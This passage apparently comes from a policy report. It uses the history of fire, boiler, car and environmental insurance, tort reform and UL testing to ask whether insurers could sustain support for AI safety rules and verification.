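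Crawford and Goh present these figures as a success for the insurers, and they probably are. But city councils had just seen Baltimore burn, and San Francisco burned in 1906. Baranoff told Rhodes that the two fires made cities and states more willing to adopt the code, so some of the $5 million would presumably have been spent even without the insurers.

Cities also had a financial reason to cooperate. The Board's inspections developed into a system for grading cities by their fire risk, according to ISO's *Origins of Public Protection Grading*, and a city that improved could lower its residents' premiums. The boards could also punish cities. In Rochester, New York, insurers who thought the city's fire department or building code was inadequate could send every property owner a notice, known as the "pink slip", that often raised premiums by a quarter or a third. Officials who neglected the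 building code therefore risked a very unpopular rise in premiums.

### Why it worked for fire

A single fire insurer had little reason to lobby for stricter building codes, because agents split large risks among many companies. Twenty or more insurers might each cover $1,000 or $2,000 of one commercial building. Suppose a town's property owners pay $1 million a year in premiums to 50 insurers of equal size, and a stricter building code would cut claims by $100,000 a year. Each insurer would save only $2,000 a year, so none would spend $20,000 to persuade the council to pass the code. A rating board that sets prices for all 50 can split that cost at $400 each. It can also promise the council that every premium in town will fall by 8% if the code passes.

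That promise costs the insurers $80,000 a year and leaves them with $20,000, which competition would probably have taken at renewal. Joint pricing therefore solves both that problem and the free-rider problem.

Insurers became much more interested in prevention when they could no longer rely on raising rates. The 1906 San Francisco earthquake and fires wiped out all the underwriting profit that American fire insurers had made since 1860. Insurers raised rates sharply after the Baltimore and San Francisco fires, but policyholders and state legislatures resisted fiercely. The factory mutuals also offered large companies an alternative. Rhodes concludes that insurance leaders were beginning to see that they could not keep raising rates to pay for great fires.

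A fire is over within hours or days, and investigators can often work out how it began. The insurer pays soon afterwards and can change what it requires from the next customer.

In the laboratory's first report, Merrill found that asbestos paper was fireproof but a poor electrical insulator. Underwriters Laboratories acknowledges that it, the National Board and other fire experts helped to make asbestos popular in houses and schools. Asbestos did stop fires, but it later killed people who had inhaled it. Fire insurers did not pay for lung disease, so they did not test for it.

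The laboratory's engineers tested roofing by directing flames from 36 burners at a model roof and dropping red-hot discs on it. Their curve for how hot a test furnace should be at each point in a test became an American standard around 1920, and it allowed them to give a fire rating to almost any type of construction. They found that ordinary plaster on wooden strips resisted a well-developed fire for about five minutes. Another laboratory could repeat the test, and the result would still apply to plaster made the next year. An AI developer may change its model within weeks of a test, and an AI agent can meet situations that the testers never thought of, so a certificate for an AI system will probably go out of date much faster.

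**Lenders.** Banks required fire insurance on property that secured a loan, as mortgage lenders still do, so anyone who borrowed to build had to buy it. "I have to have fire insurance," a Kansas City drugstore owner complained in 1898, after the local rating bureau set a price he could not afford. His creditors required it, though no law did. No requirement for AI insurance is as widespread yet, although some business customers ask AI suppliers for proof of insurance.

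### What fire insurers fought hardest for

Customers hated the price-fixing. Ohio banned it in 1885, and Schneiberg and Bartley count 24 states with such laws by 1910. Insurers evaded these laws by setting up private rating bureaus that issued "advisory" rates. Kansas went further in 1909 and gave its insurance commissioner power over rates. Insurers sued and lost in the Supreme Court in 1914.

New York reached a compromise that most states eventually copied. In 1910 and 1911 a legislative committee under Edwin Merritt investigated the fire insurers and found that most made only modest profits. It recommended letting them continue to set rates together under state supervision. As part of the compromise, insurers agreed to tie each owner's premium to the hazards of the building, a method called schedule rating, and began offering whole towns lower rates for passing a building code or demolishing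 dangerous blocks. An insurance executive assured Merritt that premiums would "go down quickly" if losses fell.

Prevention may well have reduced fires between the turn of the century and the 1960s, but customers seem to have received only part of the savings, and agents took a growing share of every premium. According to Schneiberg, who warns that the figures are patchy and hard to compare, insurers paid out roughly 55% of premiums as claims at the turn of the century and about 50% in 1910. In New York, where insurers were well organised, the figure fell to the low 40s between 1912 and 1920. In the southern states where one notorious association set rates, it was as low as 34% in the 1940s. After price competition arrived, it rose to between 50% and 60% by 1967.

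In 1944 the Supreme Court ruled that federal competition law applied to the southern association. The industry lobbied Congress, which within a year passed the McCarran-Ferguson Act, restoring most of insurers' freedom to set rates together under state supervision. Fire insurers had considerable political strength because their agents lived, voted and owned businesses in every state. Schneiberg and Bartley call these agents the industry's "political shock troops".

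As defenders of joint pricing, the fire insurers do very well on the four tests for a constituency: they stood to lose money, they were organised, they acted when the courts and the states threatened the arrangement, and they kept it up for some sixty years. The evidence on building codes, by contrast, shows insurers writing codes, paying for inspections and rewarding cities that complied, but mostly in the years after great fires, when the codes had few powerful opponents. The two causes overlapped. Advocates of joint pricing argued that rate wars broke the link between a building's fire risk and its premium, which made owners careless. Insurers who defended the rating boards were therefore also defending the means of putting pressure on cities, although that was not necessarily their motive.

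### Grading cities today

Joint pricing declined after 1950, when companies such as State Farm and Allstate began selling directly to customers at lower prices. The National Board merged into another trade association in 1964, and several rating bureaus combined in 1971 to form the Insurance Services Office (ISO), according to Property Insurance Coverage Law, a law firm's blog. ISO became a for-profit company in 1997, and insurers no longer control it. It now supplies data and advisory rates.

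ISO still grades towns on fire protection. It also grades how well they enforce their building codes, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10, and insurers can use that grade when they set premiums. In a hypothetical town of 20,000 households, each pays $1,500 a year for home insurance. The council saves $600,000 a year by dismissing most of its building inspectors, the town's grade drops, and insurers raise premiums by 4%. Each household pays $60 more a year, or $1.2 million in total, which is twice what the council saved. In this example, insurers don't need to lobby the council because homeowners have their own reason to complain.

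This kind of defence may last longer than lobbying because it doesn't depend on insurers' willingness to spend money on politics. It does depend on how many insurers use the grade, how much it changes prices, and whether residents know why their bills went up. CSIS says grading and pricing are the reason state and local governments almost always adopt the model codes. That probably gives insurers too much credit, because builders and manufacturers also benefit from having similar rules in different places.

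Insurers can also influence a town by leaving it. In 2018 a wildfire destroyed over 90% of Paradise, California, and those who rebuilt struggled to find affordable insurance. The town council worked with an insurer-funded research institute and unanimously wrote its strict wildfire standards into local law. The town has so far received little insurance in return. Mercury, a large insurer, started selling new policies there in January 2025, but by August it had issued only 50, with 200 more to come, in a town that had rebuilt about 2,600 homes.

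A similar system for AI would need somebody to grade the enforcement of AI rules, and a population that pays higher premiums when the grade falls. A house stays in one place, so its owner votes for the council whose decisions affect the premium, but a company that uses AI may be in one state, its AI supplier in another and the people it harms in a third. If California weakened its rules and premiums rose everywhere, most of the companies paying more would have no vote there.

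### Who pays for the tests

UL separated its finances from the National Board in 1917, and manufacturers' fees have supported its testing ever since. People disagree about what this means for AI. Under one proposal, governments would license independent verification organizations (IVOs), and AI developers would pay an IVO to certify them. Critics compare IVOs to the credit-rating agencies, which were under pressure before the 2008 financial crisis to be lenient with the companies that paid them. According to Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, supporters' favourite answer is that manufacturers pay UL and the public still trusts it.

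Weil thinks the history supports insurance instead. He argues that the laboratory earned its authority while it answered to fire underwriters, who stood to lose money if it passed a bad product. He accepts that payment by manufacturers works now, but he thinks this is because the person who buys a toaster is usually the one it might burn, so buyers want a strict test and manufacturers pay for one. Much of the danger from advanced AI, however, falls on people who have no say in the purchase.

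The dates do not entirely support Weil. Manufacturers helped to back the laboratory from the start. Merrill objected to press notices claiming that the National Board made large annual contributions, and said the accounts would not support them. In the same correspondence he put the insurers' contribution at a quarter of a million dollars, apparently over the laboratory's whole life, while its budget for 1916 alone was $300,000. If those figures are right, fees were already paying for most of the work before the split. The number of labels grew from 50 million a year in 1915 to 50 million a month in 1923, and most of that growth came after the insurers had stopped paying.

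Insurers kept a good deal of control over Underwriters Laboratories after 1917. They still sat on the councils that approved test results, and from 1921 to 1938 the chairman of the board was a manager at the Hartford Fire Insurance Company. The label was commercially valuable largely because underwriters relied on it. If the laboratory had passed bad wire to please a manufacturer, it would have had to answer to the insurers who paid for the fires. This supports Weil's general point, though for a different reason from his. Fire spreads, so a faulty appliance could also destroy the houses of neighbours who had never bought it, and the insurers had an interest in those houses too.

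UL's history is therefore weak evidence that verifiers work when they answer only to their clients. It is better evidence that manufacturers can pay the tester as long as a party that bears the losses helps govern it and uses its results. An IVO for AI could be set up this way if insurers that covered AI harm sat on its board and based their premiums on its certificates.

The split came from a fear of liability, which should worry people who want insurers to run the tests themselves. A National Board official told Merrill that the Board had to avoid becoming a party to lawsuits, and mentioned disputes over wire, hose and acetylene equipment. Avraham and Porat give the same fear as a reason for insurers to avoid safety inspections.

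### Boilers

Steam boilers are a useful check on the fire case because their insurance was organised differently. Boilers exploded often in the nineteenth century, and in 1866 the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, a specialist in Connecticut, began to sell regular inspections and insurance together. Weil credits insurers with building the inspection system behind boiler safety. Some of the same conditions applied as for fire, since an explosion is sudden, its cause is usually mechanical, and an inspector can look for corrosion or test whether a boiler leaks under pressure. But joint pricing was less important, because a specialist that insures many of the customers keeps most of the benefit of its own inspections.

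Public rules came much later than private inspection. Massachusetts adopted detailed rules for boiler construction in 1907, two years after an explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton killed 58 people. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers, a professional body, published a model code for other states in 1915, when private inspection was almost fifty years old. The boiler case is good evidence that an insurer can work hard on prevention, but weaker evidence that insurers bring about public rules, since a disaster and the engineering profession seem to have played a large part in producing them.

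### Success stories

The fire and boiler cases are well known because they turned out well. A search for cases where insurers made a technology safer will find UL, but it will miss those where insurers raised prices, excluded the risk or left the market, because these produced no famous institution. Patashnik and Zelizer noted the same weakness in research on policy feedback. Estimating how often insurers come to defend safety rules would require a list of dangerous technologies drawn up without knowing the outcomes. That list would include the technologies covered by cyber insurance, a market that CSIS estimates took about 20 years to mature and says never developed a way to verify its customers' security.

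Even in the fire case, it is hard to separate the insurers' contribution from other causes. American cities burned more than European ones partly because timber was cheap and Americans built quickly with it. Better firefighting and other technology improved safety in the same decades as building codes and electrical standards did. Crawford and Goh note that the number of American homes affected by fire fell by 54% between 1980 and 2023, and credit much of this to improvements that began with the National Board and the laboratory, though other changes could explain part of the fall.

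## How insurers have acted politically on air bags, tort law and climate

Fire insurers mostly pressed for building codes after great fires, while city residents were still frightened. Car insurers had a harder task in October 1981, when the American government withdrew a safety rule that carmakers disliked. The insurers sued to restore it.

### A rule that kept changing

In 1966 Congress told the Department of Transportation to set safety standards for new cars, and the department gave the job to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Standard 208, issued in 1967, required seat belts, but most people did not wear them. In 1969 the department proposed requiring "passive restraints", which protect people without any action on their part. These include air bags and the automatic belt, which attaches to the door and moves into place when the door closes.

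The government issued about 60 notices on the standard over the next 12 years, according to the Supreme Court's opinion on FindLaw. For a while, instead of passive restraints, carmakers could fit a device that stopped the car from starting until people buckled up. Drivers hated it, and Congress banned it in 1974. In 1976 Transportation Secretary William Coleman suspended the passive restraint requirement because he expected the public to resist it. His successor, Brock Adams, brought it back within months of taking office, starting with large cars in the 1982 model year. NHTSA estimated that passive restraints could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year.

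The Reagan administration reopened the question in February 1981. In April the White House proposed dropping the requirement as part of a package to help the struggling car industry, according to the federal appeals court ruling in *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co. v. Department of Transportation* (D.C. Cir. 1982). NHTSA gave a different reason when it finally rescinded the rule. In 1977 it had expected carmakers to put air bags in 60% of new cars. By 1981 they planned to use automatic belts in about 99%, and most of these belts would be easy to unhook and leave unhooked, so NHTSA decided that it could no longer justify the rule's cost of about $1 billion a year.

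By then the carmakers had spent much of the $550 million they needed to comply, but their trade association joined the case to defend the repeal. Patashnik's argument that reforms last once people are invested in them would suggest that the carmakers had some interest in keeping the rule.

### The insurers' lawsuit

State Farm, a large mutual car insurer, and the National Association of Independent Insurers each petitioned against the repeal, with a few individuals and a car owners' group as co-petitioners. The two insurance petitions had separate teams of Washington lawyers, and Merrick Garland, a future attorney general, was one of the lawyers on State Farm's brief. The opinions do not record who paid the lawyers, but State Farm and the association were the leading parties and presumably bore most of the cost.

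They had plenty of allies. The Center for Auto Safety, Public Citizen, the American Academy of Pediatrics and the car workers' union filed friend-of-the-court briefs supporting them in the appeals court, and New York's insurance regulator joined the case. Mothers Against Drunk Drivers and the American Insurance Association, another trade body, filed supporting briefs in the Supreme Court.

NHTSA had calculated that the rule would pay for itself if belt use rose from 11% to 24% of drivers, but concluded that it would not rise that much. The appeals court ruled for the insurers, and in June 1983 so did the Supreme Court, on narrower grounds. American courts can set aside an agency's decision if it is "arbitrary and capricious", which broadly means that the agency has not given a reasoned explanation. The carmakers argued that courts should review the repeal of a rule as leniently as they review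 an agency's refusal to make one. The justices disagreed because the 1966 law treated revoking a standard the same way as issuing one. Under the ruling, an agency may change its policy, but it must examine the evidence and explain how it supports the new decision.

All nine justices agreed that NHTSA had failed to do this for air bags. If people were going to unhook automatic belts, the agency could have required air bags instead, but it had not discussed that option. The carmakers' lawyers later raised problems with air bags, such as fitting them in small cars, but the Court would consider only the reasons the agency had given.

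The justices split five to four on detachable belts. The majority noted that a driver has to remember to fasten an ordinary belt on every trip, but an automatic belt keeps working until somebody unhooks it. Between 20% and 50% of drivers already wore belts some of the time, so the majority said NHTSA should have considered whether automatic belts would protect them more often. Justice Rehnquist, writing for the other four, thought the agency had explained itself well enough and that the election of a new president was a perfectly reasonable basis for weighing costs and benefits again.

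The victory was limited, because the Court sent the matter back to the department, which could have repealed the rule again with better reasons. The legal argument also works only against government agencies. The D.C. Circuit said it scrutinized the repeal because an agency is not a legislature and has to use its power for the purposes Congress gave it. A legislature does not have to justify repealing its own statute in this way. California's requirement that AI companies report their safeguards is a statute, so an insurer would have to fight its repeal mainly by lobbying.

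### How the requirement reached its final form

In July 1984 Transportation Secretary Elizabeth Dole issued a new rule much like the old one. It applied to 10% of each manufacturer's cars from September 1986, rising to all of them from September 1989. To encourage the use of air bags, a car with one counted as one and a half cars towards the quota during those years. The rule would be cancelled if, by April 1989, states with two-thirds of the country's population had passed seat belt laws that met certain conditions.

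New York State sued because it wanted a stricter rule, such as air bags in every car. The insurers sued too, but they challenged only the cancellation clause, according to the Justice Department's brief in *State of New York, et al., Petitioners v. Elizabeth Dole*. They did not object to letting carmakers use belts that people could unhook. In 1986 the appeals court decided that it was too early to rule on the clause because not enough states had passed qualifying laws. The deadline passed and the requirement stayed in place.

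In 1991 Congress ordered NHTSA to require air bags in the front seats. The final deadlines were September 1997 for cars and September 1998 for light trucks, some fifteen years after the date in the rule that the government had withdrawn. By then carmakers were using safety to sell cars, so the requirement had fewer opponents. The insurers' lawsuit had preserved it through years when it had little support in the government, but the requirement did not specify air bags until Congress acted.

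The insurers also tried routes other than the lawsuit. Around the same time, the president of the National Association of Independent Insurers testified at a Senate Finance Committee hearing, *Tax Credits for Installation of Airbags*, as did the head of the Center for Auto Safety and a former head of NHTSA.

Car insurers therefore pass three of the four tests for a constituency quite easily. They were organised, and they sued when the government withdrew the rule, although a letter of protest would have been much cheaper. Three years later they returned to court over a clause that might have cancelled the rule. The fourth test, whether they would have lost money without the rule, is much harder to judge.

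### Why car insurers wanted air bags

In 1981 NHTSA estimated that if belt use rose from 11% to 60%, the rule would prevent 8,750 deaths and 176,900 serious injuries a year, and would eventually save $4.3 billion a year in premiums across various kinds of insurance. But those savings would go to policyholders. If insurers made five cents in profit on each premium dollar, they would earn about $215 million a year less.

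Insurers may have supported the rule anyway because their premiums would fall later than their claims. They usually took several years to adjust premiums after claims fell, and air bags would reach the roads slowly, as people replaced their cars. The invented insurer from the section on theory has $100 million in premiums, $60 million in claims and $15 million in profit. Suppose air bags cut its claims by a further $1 million each year for ten years, and its premiums follow three years behind. It earns more than $15 million in each of those ten years, $20 million extra in all. Its profit then settles at $12.5 million a year, and it becomes worse off overall in about the twentieth year. An executive who expected to retire before then would have had a good reason to support the rule.

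Kneuper and Yandle offered another explanation for insurers' support of air bags in *Auto Insurers and the Air Bag* (1994). Air bags reduce injuries but make crashes more expensive to repair, so they shift claims from people to vehicles. Insurers can predict repair costs fairly well, but an injury claim may go to a jury, whose award is hard to predict. The Department of Transportation expected a replacement air bag to cost about $800, and an insurer can easily build that cost into its prices. On this account, an insurer might support air bags even if they did not reduce its total claims, because it can hold less spare capital when claims are steadier.

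*Nanny State* (1996), an article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, describes a study suggesting that total claims may not have fallen. Three economists compared cars from the 1989 to 1993 model years and found that those with air bags had higher collision claims and higher personal injury claims than those without. Steven Peterson, one of the economists, thinks people drive more aggressively when they feel protected. The higher collision claims would fit Kneuper and Yandle's account, but the higher injury claims would not. Buyers of the first cars with air bags may also have differed from other drivers in ways that are hard to measure. Insurers had been campaigning since the 1970s and could not have known these results, so the results reveal little about their motives.

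Another possible explanation is that insurers believed the research. In the early years they had sided with carmakers, preferring driver education and stricter traffic laws to changes in car design. Injury epidemiologists persuaded them that better cars would save more lives and more money. These explanations are compatible, and it is hard to tell from the insurers' behaviour how much each mattered.

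Insurers could act much more easily because the rule applied to carmakers, while the insurers' customers were drivers. State Farm could fight General Motors without losing policyholders. Its policyholders would have paid an average of about $89 more per car, by NHTSA's estimate, but as a mutual, State Farm could pass the savings on claims back to them.

A company that sells AI cover to developers would not have this freedom, because it would be defending rules that bind its own customers. The closest equivalent to State Farm would be an insurer that covered deployers, like the freight company in the earlier example, and lobbied for rules on the companies that build the models. It would pay claims when a faulty model caused a deployer to harm somebody, and stricter rules for developers would cost its customers much less. Insurers of deployers are therefore better candidates for a constituency,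 even though the largest risks may come from developers.

### Organisations that outlast a campaign

Three insurance associations set up the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in 1959. In 1969 William Haddon, a doctor who had been the first head of the federal road safety agency, became its president and turned it into a research organisation. It now crash-tests cars in its own laboratory and publishes ratings that buyers can compare. Weil cites it as a model for AI because the insurers that fund the ratings also pay crash claims. He mentions its tests of how well cars avoid hitting pedestrians, who are third parties to the sale, as the victims of a rogue AI system would be.

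The institute also gives insurers expertise they can use in political arguments, and its staff regularly comment on proposed regulations. Its ratings would continue even if the government repealed a standard, but a carmaker can ignore a bad rating if it thinks buyers won't care.

Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, founded in 1989, does more of the lobbying. It is an alliance of insurers with consumer, health and safety groups, and says it led the coalition behind the 1991 air bag law. Insurers can pay for staff who follow a rule for years, and consumer groups make it harder for opponents to dismiss the campaign as self-interest. But the partnership depends on keeping to road safety, because insurers and consumer groups have generally been on opposite sides over the right to sue.

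A more recent dispute over car safety is less informative about insurers. In 2016 the institute and NHTSA announced that 20 carmakers had agreed to make automatic emergency braking standard on nearly all new cars by September 2022. In 2024 NHTSA issued a binding rule that, from 2029, requires cars to stop without hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds of up to 62 miles an hour and to detect pedestrians in the dark. The carmakers' main trade association sued in January 2025, arguing that available technology could not meet the standard.

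It is unclear whether insurers have taken any formal part in that case. They had less need to, because government lawyers normally defend a rule when a company challenges it. In 1981 the government itself was attacking the rule, and without the insurers' petitions the opposition would have depended on groups with much less money. A fair comparison with State Farm would require an administration to abandon the braking rule, leaving insurers to decide whether to sue.

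### Limits on lawsuits

Insurers have also spent decades supporting changes that reduce what injured people can recover. Tort law covers negligence and other civil wrongs, and Americans call laws that restrict it "tort reform". The common versions are:

- caps on punitive damages, which courts award to punish a defendant;
- caps on damages for pain and suffering;
- limits on joint and several liability, which lets a victim collect the whole award from any one of several responsible defendants;
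- changes to the collateral source rule, which lets victims recover costs that their own insurance has already paid.

States passed these laws in waves, in the mid-1970s, the mid-1980s and the early 2000s. In the 1980s, 27 states limited joint and several liability. Joint and several liability matters for AI because several companies may contribute to one failure, and the deployer that made the mistake may be unable to pay damages.

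Deng and Zanjani (2018), in *What Drives Tort Reform Legislation?*, tried to explain why some states adopted tort reforms early, others late and some never. Florida, for example, passed all four kinds, while nearby South Carolina passed none. Their hazard model, which estimates the chance that a state without a given reform will adopt it in the next year, covers 1971 to 2005. It includes measures of the size of interest groups, the amount of litigation, party control, the economy and what neighbouring states had done.

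Deng and Zanjani found that the amount of litigation was the most important factor and the one that held up best across their tests. They measured it by insurers' losses on liability policies, the number of lawyers and the number of lawsuits. States also moved faster when Republicans were in control, when one party held both the legislature and the governorship, and when Democrats were relatively conservative. The size of the insurance industry is not among the main factors they report.

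That counts against the idea that states limited lawsuits simply because they had a powerful insurance lobby, but it does not show that insurers had little influence. High losses on liability policies give insurers a reason to lobby. They also raise premiums for doctors and businesses, who then lobby for themselves, and they may persuade legislators without any lobbying. The model cannot easily separate these effects. Much of the pressure for reform in the 1980s came from a belief that the liability insurance market was in crisis, as premiums rose sharply and some cover became hard to buy.

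Insurers may therefore shape the law without lobbying, because higher prices lead their customers to lobby. If cover for AI became very expensive after a run of large claims, companies that use AI would probably complain to legislators. They could ask for stricter rules on developers or for a cap on damages. A cap is easier to write, costs no company anything, and lowers premiums without requiring anybody to change a product.

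Legislators who cap damages often expect insurance to become cheaper. But the American Insurance Association, which filed a brief for State Farm in 1983, said the industry "never promised" specific savings, according to the Center for Justice & Democracy, which campaigns against tort reform. The fire insurers, by contrast, offered lower rates to towns that adopted a building code.

Premiums seem to fall when a tort limit is likely to last. Grace and Leverty (2010), in *How Tort Reform Affects Insurance Markets*, studied reforms that states passed between 1985 and 2005, some of which courts later declared unconstitutional or legislatures repealed. They estimated how likely each reform was to survive, whereas earlier studies recorded only whether a state had a reform in force, and they found that reforms reduce premiums. Insurers have little reason to cut prices if they expect a court to strike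 down a cap soon.

This gives insurers a clearer stake in keeping a cap than in keeping most safety rules. If a court strikes down a cap, victims of past accidents may be able to claim more under policies the insurer has already sold. When a safety standard is repealed, most of the extra accidents come later, when the insurer can raise premiums to cover them. Insurers were also organised, and legislatures kept returning to tort reform for three decades, so on the first, second and fourth tests they are at least as strong a constituency for limits on liability as they were for air bags. Deng and Zanjani studied how states adopted the limits, so their results cannot show how hard insurers fought to keep the ones that courts or legislatures later overturned.

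### Leaving the Net-Zero Insurance Alliance

Eight large insurers and reinsurers, including AXA, Allianz, Munich Re and Swiss Re, founded the Net-Zero Insurance Alliance in July 2021 with support from the United Nations Environment Programme. Members promised to cut the greenhouse gas emissions associated with the companies they insured to net zero by 2050. The alliance grew to about 30 members, and in January 2023 it published a method for setting targets.

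Munich Re left the Net-Zero Insurance Alliance at the end of March 2023, saying that insurers could do very little together on climate without serious antitrust risk. Zurich and Hannover Re left in April. In May the attorneys general of 23 American states wrote to the members, suggesting that their joint targets might break competition law and asking for documents. Allianz, AXA, Swiss Re and many others left within weeks. The alliance stopped requiring members to set targets that summer, and in 2024 the UN Environment Programme replaced it with a looser forum.

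This case shows what some of the same kinds of companies did when a commitment became politically difficult, though it is not a direct counterpart to State Farm because no government was repealing a rule. They had a trade body and a public promise but abandoned both in less than two years. They also had little to lose on the first test. An insurer can raise the price of flood cover each year as the climate changes, but it loses a customer immediately if it refuses to insure an oil company. Some members, particularly those with large operations in the states that objected, may have welcomed a legal reason to leave a scheme that hurt their business.

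The legal threat matters for AI insurance because the alliance asked competitors to agree on how they would treat their customers. The McCarran-Ferguson Act does not protect boycotts, and a joint refusal to insure a type of company looks rather like one. Insurers that agreed to refuse cover to AI developers without certain safeguards could face the same accusation. Lobbying together for a law requiring those safeguards would carry much less antitrust risk, because the Supreme Court has held since the 1960s that competitors may generally join forces to ask the government for a law, even one that would hurt other companies.

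## Measured effects of insurance on safety

No one can record accidents that did not happen, so researchers testing whether insurance prevents accidents have to estimate how many the same people would have had with different insurance or none. Comparing insured people with uninsured people can mislead. Trout notes that people who buy more cover against natural disasters also tend to take more precautions, apparently because they worry more, so this comparison would overstate how much insurance improves safety. The most convincing studies look at places where a change in the law altered people's insurance regardless of how careful they were.

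### Fuel tanks in Michigan

Underground steel tanks at filling stations rust, and leaked fuel can reach drinking water. In 1988 the American government issued rules requiring tank owners to show that they could pay at least $1 million per leak to clean it up and compensate anyone harmed. Many stations were small businesses, and a bad leak could cost more than the station would ever earn. Owners protested that private insurance was scarce and expensive, so many states set up public funds. Owners typically paid about $100 a year per tank, whatever its age or condition, and fuel taxes paid for most of the rest.

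By the mid-1990s the funds in Michigan and Illinois had run out of money. Illinois raised its fuel tax and kept its fund open. Michigan closed its fund to new claims, and from July 1995 its tank owners had to buy private insurance. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2009) used this difference to test whether insurance priced by risk prevents leaks. It compared 14 years of records on about 236,000 tanks in Michigan, Illinois and Indiana, which kept its fund throughout.

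The private insurers' prices varied widely. In 2004 one large insurer charged a basic premium of $185 a year for a new double-walled tank and $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old. Better leak detection and rust protection each earned a 10% discount, and an earlier leak added 10% to 20%.

The table gives the number of sites per 100 that reported a leak in an average year.

| | 1990–94 | 1996–2003 |
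|---|---|---|
| All sites, Michigan | 6.51 | 2.56 |
| All sites, Illinois | 5.23 | 2.82 |
| Sites in use throughout, Michigan | 8.08 | 3.51 |
| Sites in use throughout, Illinois | 6.27 | 3.72 |
| Sites in use throughout, Indiana | 6.04 | 3.84 |

Leaks fell everywhere, partly because federal law gave owners until 1998 to protect or replace old steel tanks, but they fell most in Michigan. If Michigan's rate had dropped only as much as Illinois's, the state would have had about 400 more leaks a year, or more than 3,000 over eight years. At an average cleanup cost of $125,000 per leak, insurers' pricing saved the state about $400 million.

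That estimate depends on what would have happened in Michigan without the change. Michigan started with more leaks and older tanks, so it had more room to improve. If its leak rate had fallen without the change by the same percentage as Illinois's, instead of by the same number of leaks, private insurance would have prevented about 250 leaks a year, or 2,000 over the period, which is still a large effect.

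Yin and colleagues also considered whether something other than safer tanks could explain the result. Many filling stations closed, but the share of sites still in use fell from about 90% to 34% in both Michigan and Illinois, so extra closures in Michigan were not the reason. But the sites that closed in Michigan had leaked more often than those that closed elsewhere, and the surviving ones got rid of more of their oldest tanks. Privately insured owners might also have hidden leaks to avoid higher premiums. Yin and colleagues think this unlikely, because the fine was $11,000 a day and anyone buying the site would test the soil, but they had little hard evidence on unreported leaks. They also had no records of what equipment owners bought, and installation dates were missing for more than half the tanks in Illinois and Indiana.

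The study compared private insurance with a subsidised fund that charged everyone the same. It is therefore strong evidence that charging by risk prevents accidents, but much weaker evidence that insured companies are safer than uninsured ones, which would have to be true for insurance to have a net regulatory effect.

Public standards also helped the insurers. Federal standards for old tanks did not become mandatory until 1998, but insurers often enforced them earlier by refusing to cover tanks that fell short. State fund officials found it much harder to refuse. An Environmental Protection Agency official told Yin and colleagues that legislators regarded payment as an entitlement, and that withholding it would have left the pollution in the ground.

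Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011), in *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?*, argue that compulsory insurance can work on small, judgment-proof companies, which have little to fear from fines and also ignore safety mandates. The argument applies better to small companies that use AI than to the largest developers, since Trout found little evidence that the largest developers are judgment-proof.

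### Drivers

Most American states made car insurance compulsory after 1970. In *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, Cohen and Dehejia (2003) studied all 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1970 to 1998. They found that the laws cut the share of uninsured drivers by about 2.4 percentage points, from a base of 12.9%, and estimated that each percentage point fewer uninsured drivers raised traffic deaths by about 2%. They attribute the increase to moral hazard: people who bought insurance only because the law required it had less to lose from a crash and drove less carefully.

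Multiplying the two figures suggests that a compulsory insurance law should raise deaths by about 5%. But when Cohen and Dehejia measured the laws' effect on deaths directly, they found no clear change. They think drivers who stayed uninsured became more careful to avoid attention, because they were now breaking the law. The 2% figure may also be too high. Nobody counts uninsured drivers, so the researchers relied on an industry estimate derived from insurance claims, and an earlier study by Derrig and colleagues had found no significant effect on deaths.

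*On the Road Again*, a study of American states from 1982 to 2006, reports an effect in the same direction as the 2% estimate. It found more traffic deaths where states raised the minimum coverage drivers had to buy, and suggests that the higher minimums gave some drivers more insurance than they would have chosen.

Cohen and Dehejia also studied "no-fault" laws, under which injured people claim from their own insurer and can sue the other driver only above some threshold. They estimated that these laws raised traffic deaths by about 6%. Trout reports that the wider research on no-fault states has found no conclusive evidence of more accidents, so this result is uncertain too. If it is right, weaker liability caused the extra deaths, because insured drivers in no-fault states had no better coverage than insured drivers elsewhere but less reason to fear a lawsuit. Limits on lawsuits against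 AI companies could have a similar effect.

Jin and Vasserman (2021), in *Buying Data from Consumers*, studied a large American insurer's introduction of driver monitoring, using records of more than a million drivers in 22 states from 2012 to 2016. New customers could plug a device into their car for up to six months to record how far, how fast and how late at night they drove, and how often they braked hard. They received a small discount for agreeing, and those with good scores paid less at renewal.

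Jin and Vasserman compared each monitored driver's claims during and after monitoring, using unmonitored customers to adjust for other changes over time. Drivers had about 30% fewer claims while they were monitored than afterwards. Their monitoring scores still predicted risk after monitoring ended, and a driver whose score was one standard deviation worse than average had 29% more claims in the next six months.

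Only 10% to 20% of new customers completed the programme. These drivers were safer to begin with, and Jin and Vasserman think people who refused may be less able to change how they drive, so monitoring everybody would probably improve safety by less than 30%. Many people also dislike being monitored, and the researchers estimated that it bothers the average driver as much as losing $93.

An AI insurer could similarly read the logs of what a client's AI agents do. The car insurance result suggests that it should do so continuously, because a company that behaves well during an annual audit may become less careful afterwards. It also suggests that the first companies to volunteer for monitoring will be those that need it least.

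### Public insurers in Switzerland and Germany

A public insurer has a monopoly on insuring buildings in 19 of Switzerland's 26 cantons, while private companies compete in the other seven. *The Limits of Competition* (von Ungern-Sternberg, 1996) compared the two systems and found that the monopolies charged 70% less for very similar coverage. They also spent substantially more on fire prevention and had much lower rates of damage. Private insurers charged more partly because they spent considerably more on sales and administration.

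This fits the theory that an insurer without rivals invests more in prevention. But the cantons differ in other ways. Most of the seven with private insurance are mountainous, and their buildings may face different risks. The figures also make it hard to tell how much damage the prevention spending avoided, because the monopolies have tended to spend more after damage rose. Voters may well put pressure on a public insurer at such times.

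Germany abolished similar monopolies in the 1990s. According to *L'abolition des monopoles d'assurances immobilières en Allemagne*, small customers' premium rates rose by about 50% within five years, and insurers' contributions to fire prevention fell massively. The fall in contributions suggests that prevention spending had depended more on the monopolies than on any national tradition of careful insurance, though it does not prove that there were more fires.

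### Police, company directors and employers

Accident statistics rarely show how an insurer affected its customers, so legal scholars have tried to find out by interviewing people in the insurance business and reading their documents.

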